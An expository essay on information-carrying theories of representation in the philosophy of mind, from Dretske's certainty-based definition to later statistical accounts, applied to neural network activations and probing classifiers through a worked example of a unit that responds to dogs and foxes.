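# Information-carrying theories of representation applied to neural network activations

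## Activations, information and probes

In the philosophy of mind, information-carrying theories of representation hold that an internal state, such as a pattern of firing in a brain, represents a thing because it carries information about that thing or reliably varies with it. Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor developed the best-known versions in the 1980s to explain representation in animals and people. Artificial neural networks are a natural place to apply these theories because anyone with access to a network can record its internal states exactly, and researchers already describe those states as representing dogs, nouns or moods.

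Much of that description rests on experiments with probes. A researcher records one layer's activations for many inputs, then trains a separate and usually much smaller model, the probe, to predict a property of the input from those activations. Suppose the probe tells photographs of dogs from other photographs with 95 per cent accuracy on images it wasn't trained on. Researchers differ on whether such a result shows that the layer represents dogs. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of error signals inside language models, treats the success of a linear probe as the standard test of whether a model has encoded a feature. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) treats probe accuracy only as a measure of how well a property can be decoded from the activations, and does not claim that the model uses what the probe finds.

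### Activations, vehicles and contents

A neural network computes in layers. It starts from the input written as a list of numbers, for example the brightness of each pixel. Each layer then multiplies the list it receives by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and puts every resulting number through a simple nonlinear function σ:

a⁽ˡ⁾(x) = σ( W⁽ˡ⁾ a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾(x) + b⁽ˡ⁾ )

The vector a⁽ˡ⁾(x) is the activation of layer l for the input x, and each of its components corresponds to one unit. Training fixes the weights and constants, while the activation depends on the input. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have more complicated layers but also produce a vector at each layer for each position in the text. An activation is a point in a space with one dimension for each unit in the layer, and a direction in that space is a weighted combination of units.

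Philosophers separate the vehicle of a representation from its content. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the terrain is the content. In a network, the vehicle might be an activation, a single unit or a direction in activation space, and the content might be *dog* or *this word is a noun*. (Weights are also candidates: Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, distinguishes contents stored in the weights from contents of the vectors passing through.) The word "feature" is used for both vehicles and contents. Iwan Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects passages from two well-known interpretability papers, one of which mostly treats features as parts of the network joined by weights, the other as properties of the picture, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Whether a vision model represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things is a question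 about content, and it may need quite different experiments from a question about vehicles, such as whether the representation is one unit or a direction across hundreds of units.

"Representation" is also used in two ways. In machine learning it often simply means an activation. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), for example, calls the vector of all hidden activations the network's internal representation of the input. In this thin sense every layer represents every input by definition, so the question about dogs hardly arises.

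Philosophers of cognitive science use "representation" in a more demanding sense. For them, a representation is about something in particular, can be wrong, and helps explain what the system does. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives an invented example. A researcher has fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to sort sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical, and it rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". The researcher suggests that the model classed "waltzes" as a verb. This suggestion may be false, but it makes a substantive claim that a state inside the model had the content *verb*, that this content was false of the word, and that the wrong verdict followed from it. A state misrepresents something when its content is false of the thing it is applied to, and an account of representation that does not allow for misrepresentation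 cannot give this kind of explanation.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that the double use is a harmless ambiguity. They define representations as internal components whose function is to encode information about things outside the system and thereby drive appropriate behaviour, and they suspect that people call activations representations because they assume activations do this. The example above supports their suspicion, since *The Tangled Web They Weave* goes on, in the same sentence, to claim that the vector must encode whatever features matter to the network's task, which is not true by definition.

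Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, criticize the same inference on a larger scale. Researchers have compared networks by checking whether inputs that lie close together in one network's activation space also lie close together in another's. The match improves as networks grow, and proponents of the "Platonic representation hypothesis" infer that the networks are converging on the structure of a single reality. Landau and Keren object that a similar arrangement of inputs doesn't settle what any state in either network is about, or which states are errors.

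### Measuring information

The theories need a measure of how much a state "carries", and the usual one comes from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. Let Z be a property that varies from input to input, such as whether an image shows a dog. Its entropy is the average uncertainty about it, in bits:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Entropy is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certain outcome. The number of possible answers to a question limits how much information an input can carry about it, however rich the input. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that a photograph of the savannah holds at most one bit about whether there is a lion in it.

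Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about Z that remains, on average, for someone who has seen the activation h. One works out the entropy of Z separately for each value of h and weights each result by how often that value occurs:

H(Z | h) = Σ p(h) H(Z | h = that value)

Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

It is zero when the activation and the property are statistically independent, and positive otherwise.

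An invented example shows the arithmetic. A researcher runs 1,000 images through a network and notes, for one unit, whether it is active.

| | Dogs | Foxes | Other things | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 380 | 60 | 10 | 450 |
| Unit inactive | 20 | 40 | 490 | 550 |
| Total | 400 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |

The overall chance of a dog is 0.4, which gives an entropy of 0.971 bits. When the unit is active, the chance rises to 380 in 450, or 84.4 per cent, and 0.624 bits of uncertainty remain. When it is inactive, the chance falls to 20 in 550, or 3.6 per cent, and 0.225 bits remain. The weighted average of the remaining uncertainty is 0.45 × 0.624 + 0.55 × 0.225 = 0.405 bits. So the unit's activity carries 0.971 − 0.405 ≈ 0.57 bits about "dog", a little under three fifths of the original entropy.

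That figure depends on both the unit and the set of images. Without the 100 foxes, the same unit carries 0.78 bits about "dog", even though it responds exactly as before to every remaining image. Anyone who wants to ground content in mutual information therefore has to specify which set of inputs counts. For a network, this could be the training data, a test set, or whatever users send.

The figure is also an average, so it assigns no value to a single occasion. Harding points out that a single activation is a constant, and a constant has zero mutual information with anything. An activation is informative only as part of a pattern of activations, and only relative to some way of decoding that pattern. Harding therefore measures the information in one activation by the certainty of a given probe's output. That certainty can be the same whether the probe is right or wrong. A probe that assigns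 an 84.4 per cent chance of a dog whenever the unit is active is equally certain for the 60 foxes and the 380 dogs. Misrepresentation happens on particular occasions, such as with one photograph of a fox, and nothing in the calculations so far identifies those occasions.

### Training and testing a probe

Researchers use probes because thousands of units with continuous values have too many possible states to tabulate, whereas the states of a single on-off unit can be counted. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the experiment. The original network is trained on its own task, such as judging whether a review is favourable. A second dataset has labels for the property of interest, such as the part of speech of each word. The researcher runs this dataset through the network without changing its weights, records the activations at one layer, and splits the labelled activations into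 training and test sets that share no inputs. The researcher then trains the probe on the training set to predict the labels from the activations, and scores it on the test set.

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's components for each possible label, adds a constant, and converts the sums into probabilities. Other probes first pass the activation through one or more nonlinear layers. Neither kind of probe affects the network, which is why Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. They meant a probe to test whether a given part of the model contains any information about some factor.

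Training a probe minimises its cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the true label Z. The expected loss cannot be lower than the conditional entropy H(Z | h), because no probe can extract more information about the label than the activation h contains. Subtracting the expected loss from H(Z) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information between Z and h.

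Suppose a probe reads only the dog-and-fox unit and announces a 90 per cent chance of a dog when it is active and 10 per cent when it is not. Its loss on the 1,000 images is 0.437 bits, which guarantees at least 0.53 bits of information. A probe that announced 84.4 and 3.6 per cent would reach the full 0.57. The bound works in one direction only. Belinkov quotes an early probing paper on which "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state", but a poor score is equally compatible with a poor probe. (On a finite test set, the measured loss is also only an estimate of the expected one.)

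Researchers more often report accuracy than loss. Guessing "dog" exactly when the unit is active gives the right answer on 910 of the 1,000 images, compared with 600 for always guessing "not a dog". Belinkov stresses that the score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the network. How much accuracy can establish about the network is a separate question.

### Three levels of representation

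In *Use and usability*, a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the existing uses of "representation" into three levels, according to whether a state carries information, whether that information is usable, and whether the system uses it. They do not give a single answer for every purpose to the question of whether the unit represents dogs.

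At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about, as long as the statistical dependence is not spurious. The dog-and-fox unit carries 0.57 bits about "dog" and about 0.007 bits about "fox", so strictly it represents both. Heart rate likewise represents excitement. Because mutual information is symmetrical, causes represent their effects as well as the reverse. Baker and colleagues defend this permissive notion as a working tool because it lets researchers study the mathematical properties of activations without first arguing over whether they are "really" representations.

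An account based only on information cannot explain misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image, who reaches left for an object on the right. The wearer's internal states depend on the scene as tightly as those of someone without the glasses, so measuring information reveals no difference between the two people and no error that would explain the bad reach. Similarly, the 60 foxes that activate the unit lower its information about dogs, but none of those activations counts as a mistake at Level 1.

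At Level 2 the information must be relevant to the system's goals, or be in a format that some plausible reader could exploit, or both. A signal can meet one requirement without meeting the other. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, which matters for many tasks, but a simple readout cannot extract it. A rat may have easily readable signals about the texture of a maze wall but no use for them. Alain and Bengio illustrate the importance of format by comparing a photograph of a lion with a page of raw computer code representing the lion. The code contains more information, but a person could recognize the danger only from the photograph. Linear probing is a typical Level 2 method, since choosing a linear probe involves an assumption about what the rest of the system could read.

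Level 2 allows for error. Some people see faces in electrical outlets. If a brain area responds the same way to faces and outlets, then at Level 1 it represents "face or outlet" and is never wrong, but relative to the task of recognising people, its response to an outlet is a misrepresentation. Similarly, if the network's task is to find dogs, the unit's responses to the 60 foxes and 10 other things are errors. But which responses count as errors depends on how the task is described. If the task is to find members of the dog family, the responses to the 60 foxes are no longer errors, and the 40 foxes that leave the unit inactive become misses. Baker and colleagues concede that Level 2 offers no way to settle which description of a task is right.

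*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a paper on how to audit benchmark measurements, draws a similar three-way division and specifies more exactly what each claim depends on. A state encodes a property if the mutual information between them is above zero, so encoding depends only on those two. Decodability also depends on a family of permitted readouts and a tolerance for error. Use is a fact about the whole model. The paper proves that encoding does not imply decodability, and the dog-and-fox unit is an example. Even the best possible readout of its on-or-off activity errs on 90 images in 1,000, so "dog" is not decodable from it at a tolerance of 5 per cent, despite the 0.57 bits.

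Level 3 concerns what the state does. Neuroscientists regard a region of the monkey brain called MT as representing the direction of motion partly because interfering with it changes the animal's decisions about which way a field of dots is moving. To test the dog-and-fox unit, a researcher would force it off while the network processes a picture of a dog and see whether the output changes. At this level, particular events can count as errors. A state misrepresents when its effect would have been appropriate if something absent had been present, as when a robot's hand closes on empty air. If the network labels a certain fox "dog" because this unit was active, the unit is a good candidate for the state that misrepresented the fox.

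Even so, a state's causal role may not determine what it represents. Biologists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain drives it to snap at prey, but they still dispute whether the activity there represents food or small moving objects. Level 3 also excludes states that have no effect yet, such as a memorised phrase in a language someone has just started learning.

Baker and colleagues insist that the levels are neither a ranking nor a nested series, and that work at each is legitimate. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, they informally polled visitors to their poster about the level at which they thought about representations and the level at which they published. Some said they thought at a higher level than they published, and nobody said the reverse. The sample was small and self-selected, but the same gap appears in the question about the 95 per cent probe. The probe's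 result establishes a representation of dogs at Level 1, and at Level 2 if the probe is linear and linear readout is a fair assumption about the network. A reader who takes "the layer represents dogs" to explain what the network does is making a Level 3 claim, for which the probe supplies no evidence.

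## Dretske's theory of information and content

Mutual information is an average over many inputs, so it does not specify what information one activation carries about one photograph. Fred Dretske's book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) defines the information a signal carries on a single occasion. As Dretske points out in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), one can average the amounts of information in several messages but not their contents, such as the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. He also wanted information to exist whether or not anyone interprets it, because he hoped to use it to explain how some physical systems come to have thoughts, and the explanation would be circular if information presupposed a thinker.

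### The definition

A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

Here s is an item at the source of the signal, F is a property, and k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading makes it certain that there is. The second clause excludes anything the receiver could have been sure of without the signal. Dretske illustrates k with a chess player who hears that her opponent's knight did not move to a particular square. If she knows that only one other square was open to it, the message carries the information that the knight is on that other square. Someone who knows nothing about the position learns only that the knight did not move to the square mentioned.

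The connection has to be lawful. A thermometer in one room carries no information about the room next door, even if both are at 72°F, because it would read the same if the other room were colder.

On this definition, the dog-and-fox unit from the earlier example carries no information about dogs, although by Shannon's measure it carries 0.57 bits about "dog". When the unit is active, the probability that the image shows a dog is 380/450, or 0.84. When it is inactive, the probability that the image shows something other than a dog is 530/550, or 0.96. Both probabilities are below the 1 that Dretske requires. If the ten images of other things had not activated the unit, its activity would have carried the information that the image shows a dog or a fox.

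### Why nothing below 1 will do

Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. One is that a lower threshold would allow a signal to carry two pieces of information without carrying their conjunction, which he finds unacceptable. Suppose the threshold were 0.95, and an activation made it 0.95 likely that a picture shows a dog and, independently, 0.95 likely that the scene is outdoors. The activation would carry both pieces of information. But the probability that both are true is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, so it would not carry the information that the picture shows a dog outdoors.

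The same multiplication makes a threshold below 1 conflict with what Dretske calls the Xerox principle, according to which, if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. With a threshold of 0.95, the probability of A given C may be only 0.90 when each link just meets the threshold, so C would not carry the information that A even though both links passed.

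Dretske's remaining reason for requiring a probability of 1 comes from the theory of knowledge. If someone draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody can know from those proportions alone that the ball is red. Better odds don't help, since someone with one ticket in a fair million-ticket lottery cannot know before the draw that it will lose. Dretske defines knowledge as belief caused by information, so information has to rule out even the unlikely cases, and any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary.

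In *Probability and information*, a reply to the book, Suppes finds the first two reasons unconvincing. Conclusions that rest on many premises are less secure than each premise, and copies of copies get worse, but he regards both facts as ordinary decay of information that sensible people allow for. He adds that people ordinarily speak of information where they lack certainty. For example, a lawyer's office can have information about the lawyer's travel plans without knowing exactly where he is. Suppes makes the same point about science, where particle counters always miss some particles and register some false alarms, yet it would be absurd to say that experiments with them convey no information. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, calls this the Stringency Problem. Real signals hardly ever raise a probability to 1, so the definition does not apply to most of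 the signals that perception and behaviour depend on.

Suppes has the stronger argument about representation. The lottery case is the hardest of the three to answer, but it concerns knowledge, and a state can represent a dog without being knowledge of one. Giving up certainty does create a problem for Dretske's account of content, though. The account depends on which pieces of information carry which others, and those relations fit together only if the Xerox principle holds. Later theories that accept weaker probabilities need another way to select a content.

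### What may count as fixed

Dretske expected the complaint that nothing is ever certain. He answers that people always calculate probabilities against a background they treat as stable. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken, or a prankster could tamper with the leads, but engineers ignore such possibilities when they call the instrument noiseless. Dretske calls the stable background the channel conditions and sets the probability of their failing at zero. He compares this with calling a refrigerator empty although it is full of air. He concedes that people choose what to hold fixed partly on pragmatic grounds, and thinks that everyday judgements about knowledge involve the same choice.

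For a network, the natural channel conditions are that the weights stay the same, the hardware computes correctly and the image file is intact. None of these conditions rules out a fox. Dretske is strict about a similar case. He holds that you cannot see that Jimmy has come home if it might have been his twin Johnny, even when Johnny rarely comes home at that hour. Foxes make up a tenth of the images in the example, so they are not a remote possibility. Scarantino makes the same point about a doorbell. Even if the wiring is sound, some children press the button and run away, so a ring does not make it certain that there is a visitor.

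Almost any unit can carry almost any information if the channel conditions can be chosen to exclude whichever images keep the probability below 1. Excluding the 60 foxes and 10 other things that activate the unit raises the probability of a dog to 1. If the conditions instead exclude the 380 dogs and the same 10 other things, the probability of a fox is 1, and the unit carries the information that the picture shows a fox.

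A restriction with an independent motive is easier to defend. Foxes never appear on a camera in a boarding kennel, so the unit might really carry information about dogs there. In a wildlife park, the same network would carry none. This position is coherent, but it makes carrying information about dogs depend on where the network is used as well as on the network itself. It also leaves no room for mistakes, because the unit carries information about dogs only in places where its activation guarantees that a dog is present.

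Cummins (1989), in *Covariance II*, raises a related difficulty for theories that define content by what would cause a state under ideal conditions. To guarantee that a cat produces the internal symbol for cats, one has to assume that the system attends properly and draws the right inferences from what it already knows. Those are facts about representation, which the theory was meant to explain. Defining ideal conditions as conditions like those on some occasion when everything went well avoids representational terms but explains nothing. Dretske's definition is open to the same objection, since its k refers to knowledge. Dretske replied that repeated application of the definition would eventually eliminate k, but Scarantino knows of nowhere that anyone has worked this out.

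Philosophers also dispute what kind of probability the definition uses. Cohen's *Information and Content* credits Loewer's *Information and belief* (1983) with raising the issue. If the probability is a frequency in a sample, a unit that responds only to dogs in 1,000 test images satisfies the definition, even if the next fox would activate it. If it is somebody's degree of confidence, information is no longer objective. Dretske himself says that a law of nature or logic prevents r from occurring when s is not F, which Scarantino treats as a second definition. This requirement is stricter still. A network's arithmetic fixes its activation for every possible image, but which of those images come from dogs depends on what animals there are and what they look like, and no law rules out a fox that looks like a dog in a photograph.

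### Selecting a content

A signal that carries one piece of information also carries many others. A signal that carries the information that a figure is square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it is not a circle. The sound of a doorbell carries the information that the bell is ringing, and if the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, the sound carries that too. Dretske says that one piece of information is nested in another when the second carries the first. But a person can believe that the bell is ringing without having any belief about the button, so a theory of content needs a rule for determining which of the nested pieces of information is the content.

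Dretske's rule depends on a distinction between analog and digital form, terms he uses in an unusual sense. A signal carries the information that s is F in digital form if it carries no information about s beyond what is nested in s's being F. If it also carries more specific information about s, it carries the information that s is F in analog form. The spoken sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries its information digitally. A photograph of the cup carries the same information in analog form, because it also shows roughly how much coffee there is and what the cup looks like.

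*Sensation and Perception*, an excerpt from Dretske's book (1981), uses a mechanical example to show how classification requires losing information. A speedometer registers a car's speed, from 0 to 99 mph, and feeds a device with four tones that tell a novice driver which gear to use. The third tone sounds at every speed from 25 to 49 mph. If all speeds are equally likely, the speedometer carries about 6.6 bits and the third tone 2 bits. The tone classifies the speed because it loses the exact value, so that the device treats 32 and 43 mph alike. Dretske holds that a system recognises nothing until it has discarded information in this way. Perception delivers rich information in analog form, and learning a concept means acquiring the ability to extract one piece of it.

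In an image classifier, the early activations resemble the speedometer because they carry a lot of information about pose, lighting and background, while the final label resembles a tone. By Dretske's standard, a layer that preserves everything about the picture has not yet classified it. This conflicts with the habit of treating an activation as a better representation of dogs the more a probe can recover from it.

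Cohen states the resulting rule that a state has the semantic content p if it carries the information that p and no other information in which p is nested. Roughly, the content is the most specific information the state carries.

Dretske's rule has an awkward result for a well-known piece of evidence about language models. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that probes show that such models meet the information-carrying condition on representation. Their main example is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. That is short of certainty, although the errors may come from the probes rather than the activations. If the activation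 preserves the whole list of moves, it carries the information about the board with probability 1, because the moves and the rules of the game fix the position. But the position is then nested in the moves and not vice versa, since different games can lead to the same position. Dretske's rule therefore selects the list of moves as the content and excludes the board position, which is what the researchers were looking for.

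Cohen points out a worse result for properties that necessarily occur together. Wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached rabbit parts, and vice versa. A signal that carries information about one therefore carries information about the other, and each piece of information is nested in the other. Dretske accepted that no signal could have one of these contents without the other, but his rule gives the signal neither content, because it excludes any information nested in other information the signal carries.

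### Error and the learning period

On Dretske's definition, information cannot be false, because if r makes it certain that s is F, then s is F whenever r occurs. Dretske accepts this consequence, comparing false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. In the later *Epistemology & Information*, he objects to calling "Paris is the capital of Italy" information merely because a computer can store it as easily as the truth.

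So when a fox activates the unit, the activation does not carry false information about a dog. But one such response, in relevant conditions, brings the probability of a dog given the activation below 1, so the unit's 380 correct responses do not carry information about dogs either.

Beliefs can be false, so their content has to come from something other than the information they carry at the time. Dretske compares them to maps. Blue ink on a map means water because map-makers use it to carry that information, and it still means water when a careless map-maker uses it for an area of dry land. Nobody assigns meanings to brain states, but they can acquire meaning through learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects her answers, until some structure in her head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. Dretske does not explain how the child manages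 this. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the plane has triggered a structure that developed to carry information about birds, and she has a false belief.

Every lesson about water is also a lesson about something containing oxygen atoms. According to Dretske, the child still learns the concept of water rather than oxygen because the content depends on which properties of the signal cause her response. We can identify those properties by testing her with air or rust, which contain oxygen but don't prompt her to say "water".

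The best-known objections come from Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* presents them, the first is that learning has no principled end. Children use a word both rightly and wrongly for a long time, and no particular moment separates practice from mistakes. The second applies even if learning does have an end. Suppose a pupil finishes training with a symbol for dogs, and then a fox triggers it. The same fox would have triggered the symbol just before training ended. Her training therefore fits "dog or fox" as well as "dog", and if the symbol means "dog or fox", she has made no mistake. Appealing to the teacher's intention that she learn "dog" would explain the content of her state by the content of the teacher's.

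Cohen adds that a learning period cannot explain how an innate state could be in error. Cohen also reports a case from Loewer in which a child learns the word "aardvark" entirely from pictures. Throughout the learning period, her state carries information about pictures of aardvarks, yet the word means the animal.

### Training as a learning period

Fodor's complaint about the end of learning has less force against networks, because training ends with a final weight update, which is usually logged. Goldstein and Levinstein take Dretske to mean the information that a state carries at the end of its learning period, so early errors would not matter. But engineers often stop training because the budget has run out or the scores have levelled off, and neither is evidence that a given unit has become reliable. A language model also has more than one point that could count as the end of learning,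 since developers first train it to predict text and then adjust it towards answers that people or other models rate highly.

The other objection becomes harder to resist with a network. Showing a child the fox before learning ends is a thought experiment, but a researcher can load a network's weights from the last step of training and show the network the fox. If the fox activates the unit after training, it also activates the unit at that last step, since the weights are the same. *Naturalizing Semantics*, a thesis on Fodor and Dretske, likewise argues that the appeal to learning does not make misrepresentation possible. If a law really connected the state with dogs during training, the fox could not trigger that state afterwards unless the system changed.

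Networks also make errors during training. Dretske describes a learning situation in which the signals are good enough to deliver the required information. But a network learns largely from its errors, because with the usual cross-entropy loss a confident wrong answer changes the weights much more than a confident right one. It may still make errors at the end of training. If the table for the dog-and-fox unit came from the final pass through the training images, the probability of a dog would be 0.84 during the learning period too, and the unit would have carried no information about dogs in that period that could become its content.

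A network that fits its training labels perfectly has the same problem if some of the labels are wrong. If the labellers had marked 60 foxes as dogs, a unit active for exactly the images labelled "dog" would carry the information that an image has that label, but not that it shows a dog. Dismissing the mislabelled foxes because the labellers meant to mark only dogs appeals to the teacher's intentions again. Loewer's aardvark example raises a problem even with perfect labels, because an image classifier trains entirely on pictures. If a photograph of a dog carries the information that there was a dog in front of the camera, that information is nested in the information about the photograph, and Dretske's rule selects the latter as the unit's content.

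In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske put more weight on function. During learning, a state gains control over behaviour because it indicates something. Indicating that thing then becomes the state's function, which it can fail to perform. The Stanford entry illustrates the general idea with a column of mercury, which responds to both temperature and atmospheric pressure. If its function is to measure temperature, it is a thermometer, and a change in pressure can make it wrong. Similarly, a unit with the function of indicating dogs would misrepresent a fox that activated it as a dog. Dretske also relaxed the demand for a law and, as Scarantino reports, now asked only that something explain why the correlation persists. But the correlation still had to be perfect, so a unit that never did better than 0.84 in training would not have indicated dogs and could not have acquired the function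 of indicating them.

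## Statistical thresholds weaker than certainty

Because Dretske requires certainty, the dog-and-fox unit carries no information about dogs on his theory, even though dogs cause 380 of its 450 activations. Later theories drop this requirement. In some, a signal is informative whenever it changes a probability. In others, a state represents whatever it has the strongest statistical link with, even a weak one. Under both approaches, the unit can carry information about dogs and still respond to a fox, but they differ on whether that response is a mistake.

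### Changing a probability

On Scarantino's account, a signal r is informative about whether s is F whenever it changes the probability that s is F, given some background data d:

P(s is F | r, d) ≠ P(s is F | d)

The information is positive if the signal raises the probability and negative if it lowers it. Its amount is

log₂ [ P(s is F | r, d) / P(s is F | d) ]

This measure is pointwise, meaning it applies to one signal and one state of affairs. Its average over every combination of signal and state, weighted by how often each combination occurs, is Shannon's mutual information. When the dog-and-fox unit is active, the probability of a dog rises from 0.40 to 0.84 (1.08 bits), the probability of a fox rises from 0.10 to 0.13 (0.42 bits), and the probability of anything else falls from 0.50 to 0.02 (−4.49 bits).

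Nicholas Shea proposed a similar definition in 2007. A state R carries the correlational information that condition C obtains if, for a common natural reason within some region of space and time,

chance(C | R occurs) > chance(C | R does not occur)

The unit passes this test for dogs (0.84 against 0.04) and also for foxes (0.13 against 0.07). Scarantino objects to the wording because a signal that raises a probability from 1 to 2 per cent would carry "the information that C obtains", which sounds like conclusive support. Scarantino also does not require a common reason for the correlation. If every coin in someone's pocket happens to be silver, learning that a coin came from that pocket is informative, though it would be no guide to a coin put there tomorrow. So a chance correlation in a test set of 1,000 images counts as information for Scarantino but not for Shea. Anyone who wants to predict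 the unit's behaviour on new images has reason to prefer Shea's version.

Brian Skyrms (2010) identifies the content of a signal with the list of changes it makes to the probabilities of states. For the active unit the list is ⟨1.08, 0.42, −4.49⟩, for dogs, foxes and other things in that order. Scarantino replies that a full statement of content should also include the states, which the numbers alone don't specify, and the resulting probabilities, which a receiver needs. Skyrms also derives a proposition from the list, that one of the states the signal has not ruled out obtains. Since all three kinds of image sometimes activate the unit, its proposition would be "dog, fox or something else", which is true of every picture in the set. Jonathan Birch objects that propositions of this kind can never be false.

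Scarantino's contents cannot be false in the relevant way either. An eagle alarm call given when no eagle is present still carries information about eagles, because it raises the probability that one is there. Likewise, the unit's response to a fox raises the probability that the image shows a dog, even though it shows a fox. Scarantino accepts this because the theory is meant as a starting point for theories of representation rather than as one itself.

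### The strongest link

The comparative theories do aim to explain representation. According to Sebastián and Artiga in *Information and Metacognition*, they compare rivals to avoid having to set a threshold. Any threshold below 1 looks arbitrary, as Dretske had said, and will probably exclude some real representations and admit some states that represent nothing.

Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, compares success rates. For a kind of thing K and a mental symbol t, the success rate is

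(times that members of K have caused t) / (times that members of K have caused any symbol at all)

For Rupert, a symbol refers to the natural kind with the highest success rate, which is how often the kind causes that symbol when it causes any symbol at all. Horses may cause only 5 per cent of someone's "horse" thoughts, with the rest coming from conversation or trains of thought. But when horses cause this person to think of anything, they almost always cause "horse", so their success rate may be above 99 per cent. A cow on a dark night also causes "horse" now and then, but cows usually cause other symbols. "Horse" therefore refers to horses, and the cow has caused an error. Rupert applies this principle only to simple symbols whose reference doesn't depend on the thinker's intentions, such as an infant's symbol for objects. If each image counts as an occasion on which the network produces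 some symbol, the dog-and-fox unit has success rates of 0.95 for dogs and 0.60 for foxes, so it refers to dogs.

Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, adds a comparison between representations. State Rᵢ represents Sᵢ if and only if, for every rival j,

P(Rᵢ | Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ | Sⱼ) and P(Sᵢ | Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ | Rⱼ)

The left-hand condition compares possible causes of the state, much as Rupert does, while the right-hand condition compares the state with other states in the same system. A brain state that responds to all mammals might respond most reliably to dogs, but it would not represent dogs if another state made the presence of a dog more probable. Chris Eliasmith also considers both directions, and takes the content to be the set of causally related events that has the highest statistical dependence on the neural response across all stimulus conditions.

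Usher calls the underlying quantity mutual information, but it is Scarantino's pointwise measure. Weissglass (2020), in *Greatest surprise reduction semantics*, also builds on the pointwise measure, and takes a signal to be about the event whose probability it raises by the largest factor. Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, uses average mutual information instead. On this theory, called maxMI, the content of a representation R is the candidate E with the highest I(E; R). In Heemskerk's example, a neuron that helps to recognise faces might represent the distance between the eyes, the distance between the ears or the width of the mouth, and its content is whichever has the highest mutual information with it. The candidates have to be quantities that the senses can discriminate, and the role of the neuron's subsystem in a capacity such as face recognition narrows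 them further. Heemskerk argues that neuroscientists already follow this theory implicitly.

### Scoring the candidates

On the dog-and-fox unit the two measures disagree.

| Candidate content | P(active \| candidate) | Pointwise measure (bits) | Average mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Dog | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.57 |
| Dog or fox | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Dog that activates the unit | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.68 |
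| Anything that activates the unit | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.99 |

Average mutual information is higher for "dog or fox" than for "dog" because it is calculated over every image. If the candidate is "dog", the 60 foxes that activate the unit count as unexplained activity among the non-dogs, and grouping foxes with dogs explains most of that activity. By this measure the unit represents "dog or fox", so its responses to foxes are correct.

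The pointwise measure ranks "dog" above "dog or fox", as common sense does, but only because dogs activate the unit at a higher rate than foxes. By Bayes' theorem the measure equals log₂ [P(active | s)/P(active)], and P(active) is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on how reliably each candidate activates the unit. The rate for "dog or fox" is a weighted average of the rates for dogs and for foxes, so a disjunction can never score higher than its best part. Likewise, a narrower class with a higher rate always ranks above a broader one. If the unit responded to all 100 labradors in the set and to 280 of the 300 other dogs, "labrador" would rank above "dog". The highest-ranked classes are those whose members always activate the unit, such as "dog that activates the unit" or a single photograph that happens to activate it.

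"Anything that activates the unit" gets the highest possible score on both measures, and a unit with that content could never misrepresent anything. The list of candidates prevents this result. Rupert's restriction to natural kinds excludes that content, and Heemskerk's appeal to the role of the subsystem is meant to have a similar effect. Rupert counts as natural any kind that is useful in a successful science, provided that the science isn't itself about thoughts and meanings. This excludes "dog that activates the unit", but it probably allows the dog family, whose only members in this image set are the dogs and the foxes. Labradors might qualify too, since geneticists study breeds. So the choice of measure decides whether "dog" beats "dog or fox", and the choice of candidates decides whether either of them wins, but the statistics don't determine which measure or candidates to use.

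### Objections to the strongest link

Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, accept that the comparative theories allow for some error, but they object that the theories cannot classify some very reliable mistakes as mistakes. The dronefly is a harmless insect that predators avoid because it looks like a honeybee. If a predator's brain state responded slightly more reliably to droneflies than to bees, it would represent droneflies on Usher's and Rupert's accounts. That would leave unexplained why the predator avoids a safe meal, which is easy to explain if the state means "bee" or "dangerous insect". The same problem could easily arise in a network. If plush toys activated a unit 99 per cent of the time and real dogs 95 per cent, the unit would represent plush toys on these accounts, even if the network's job was to find dogs.

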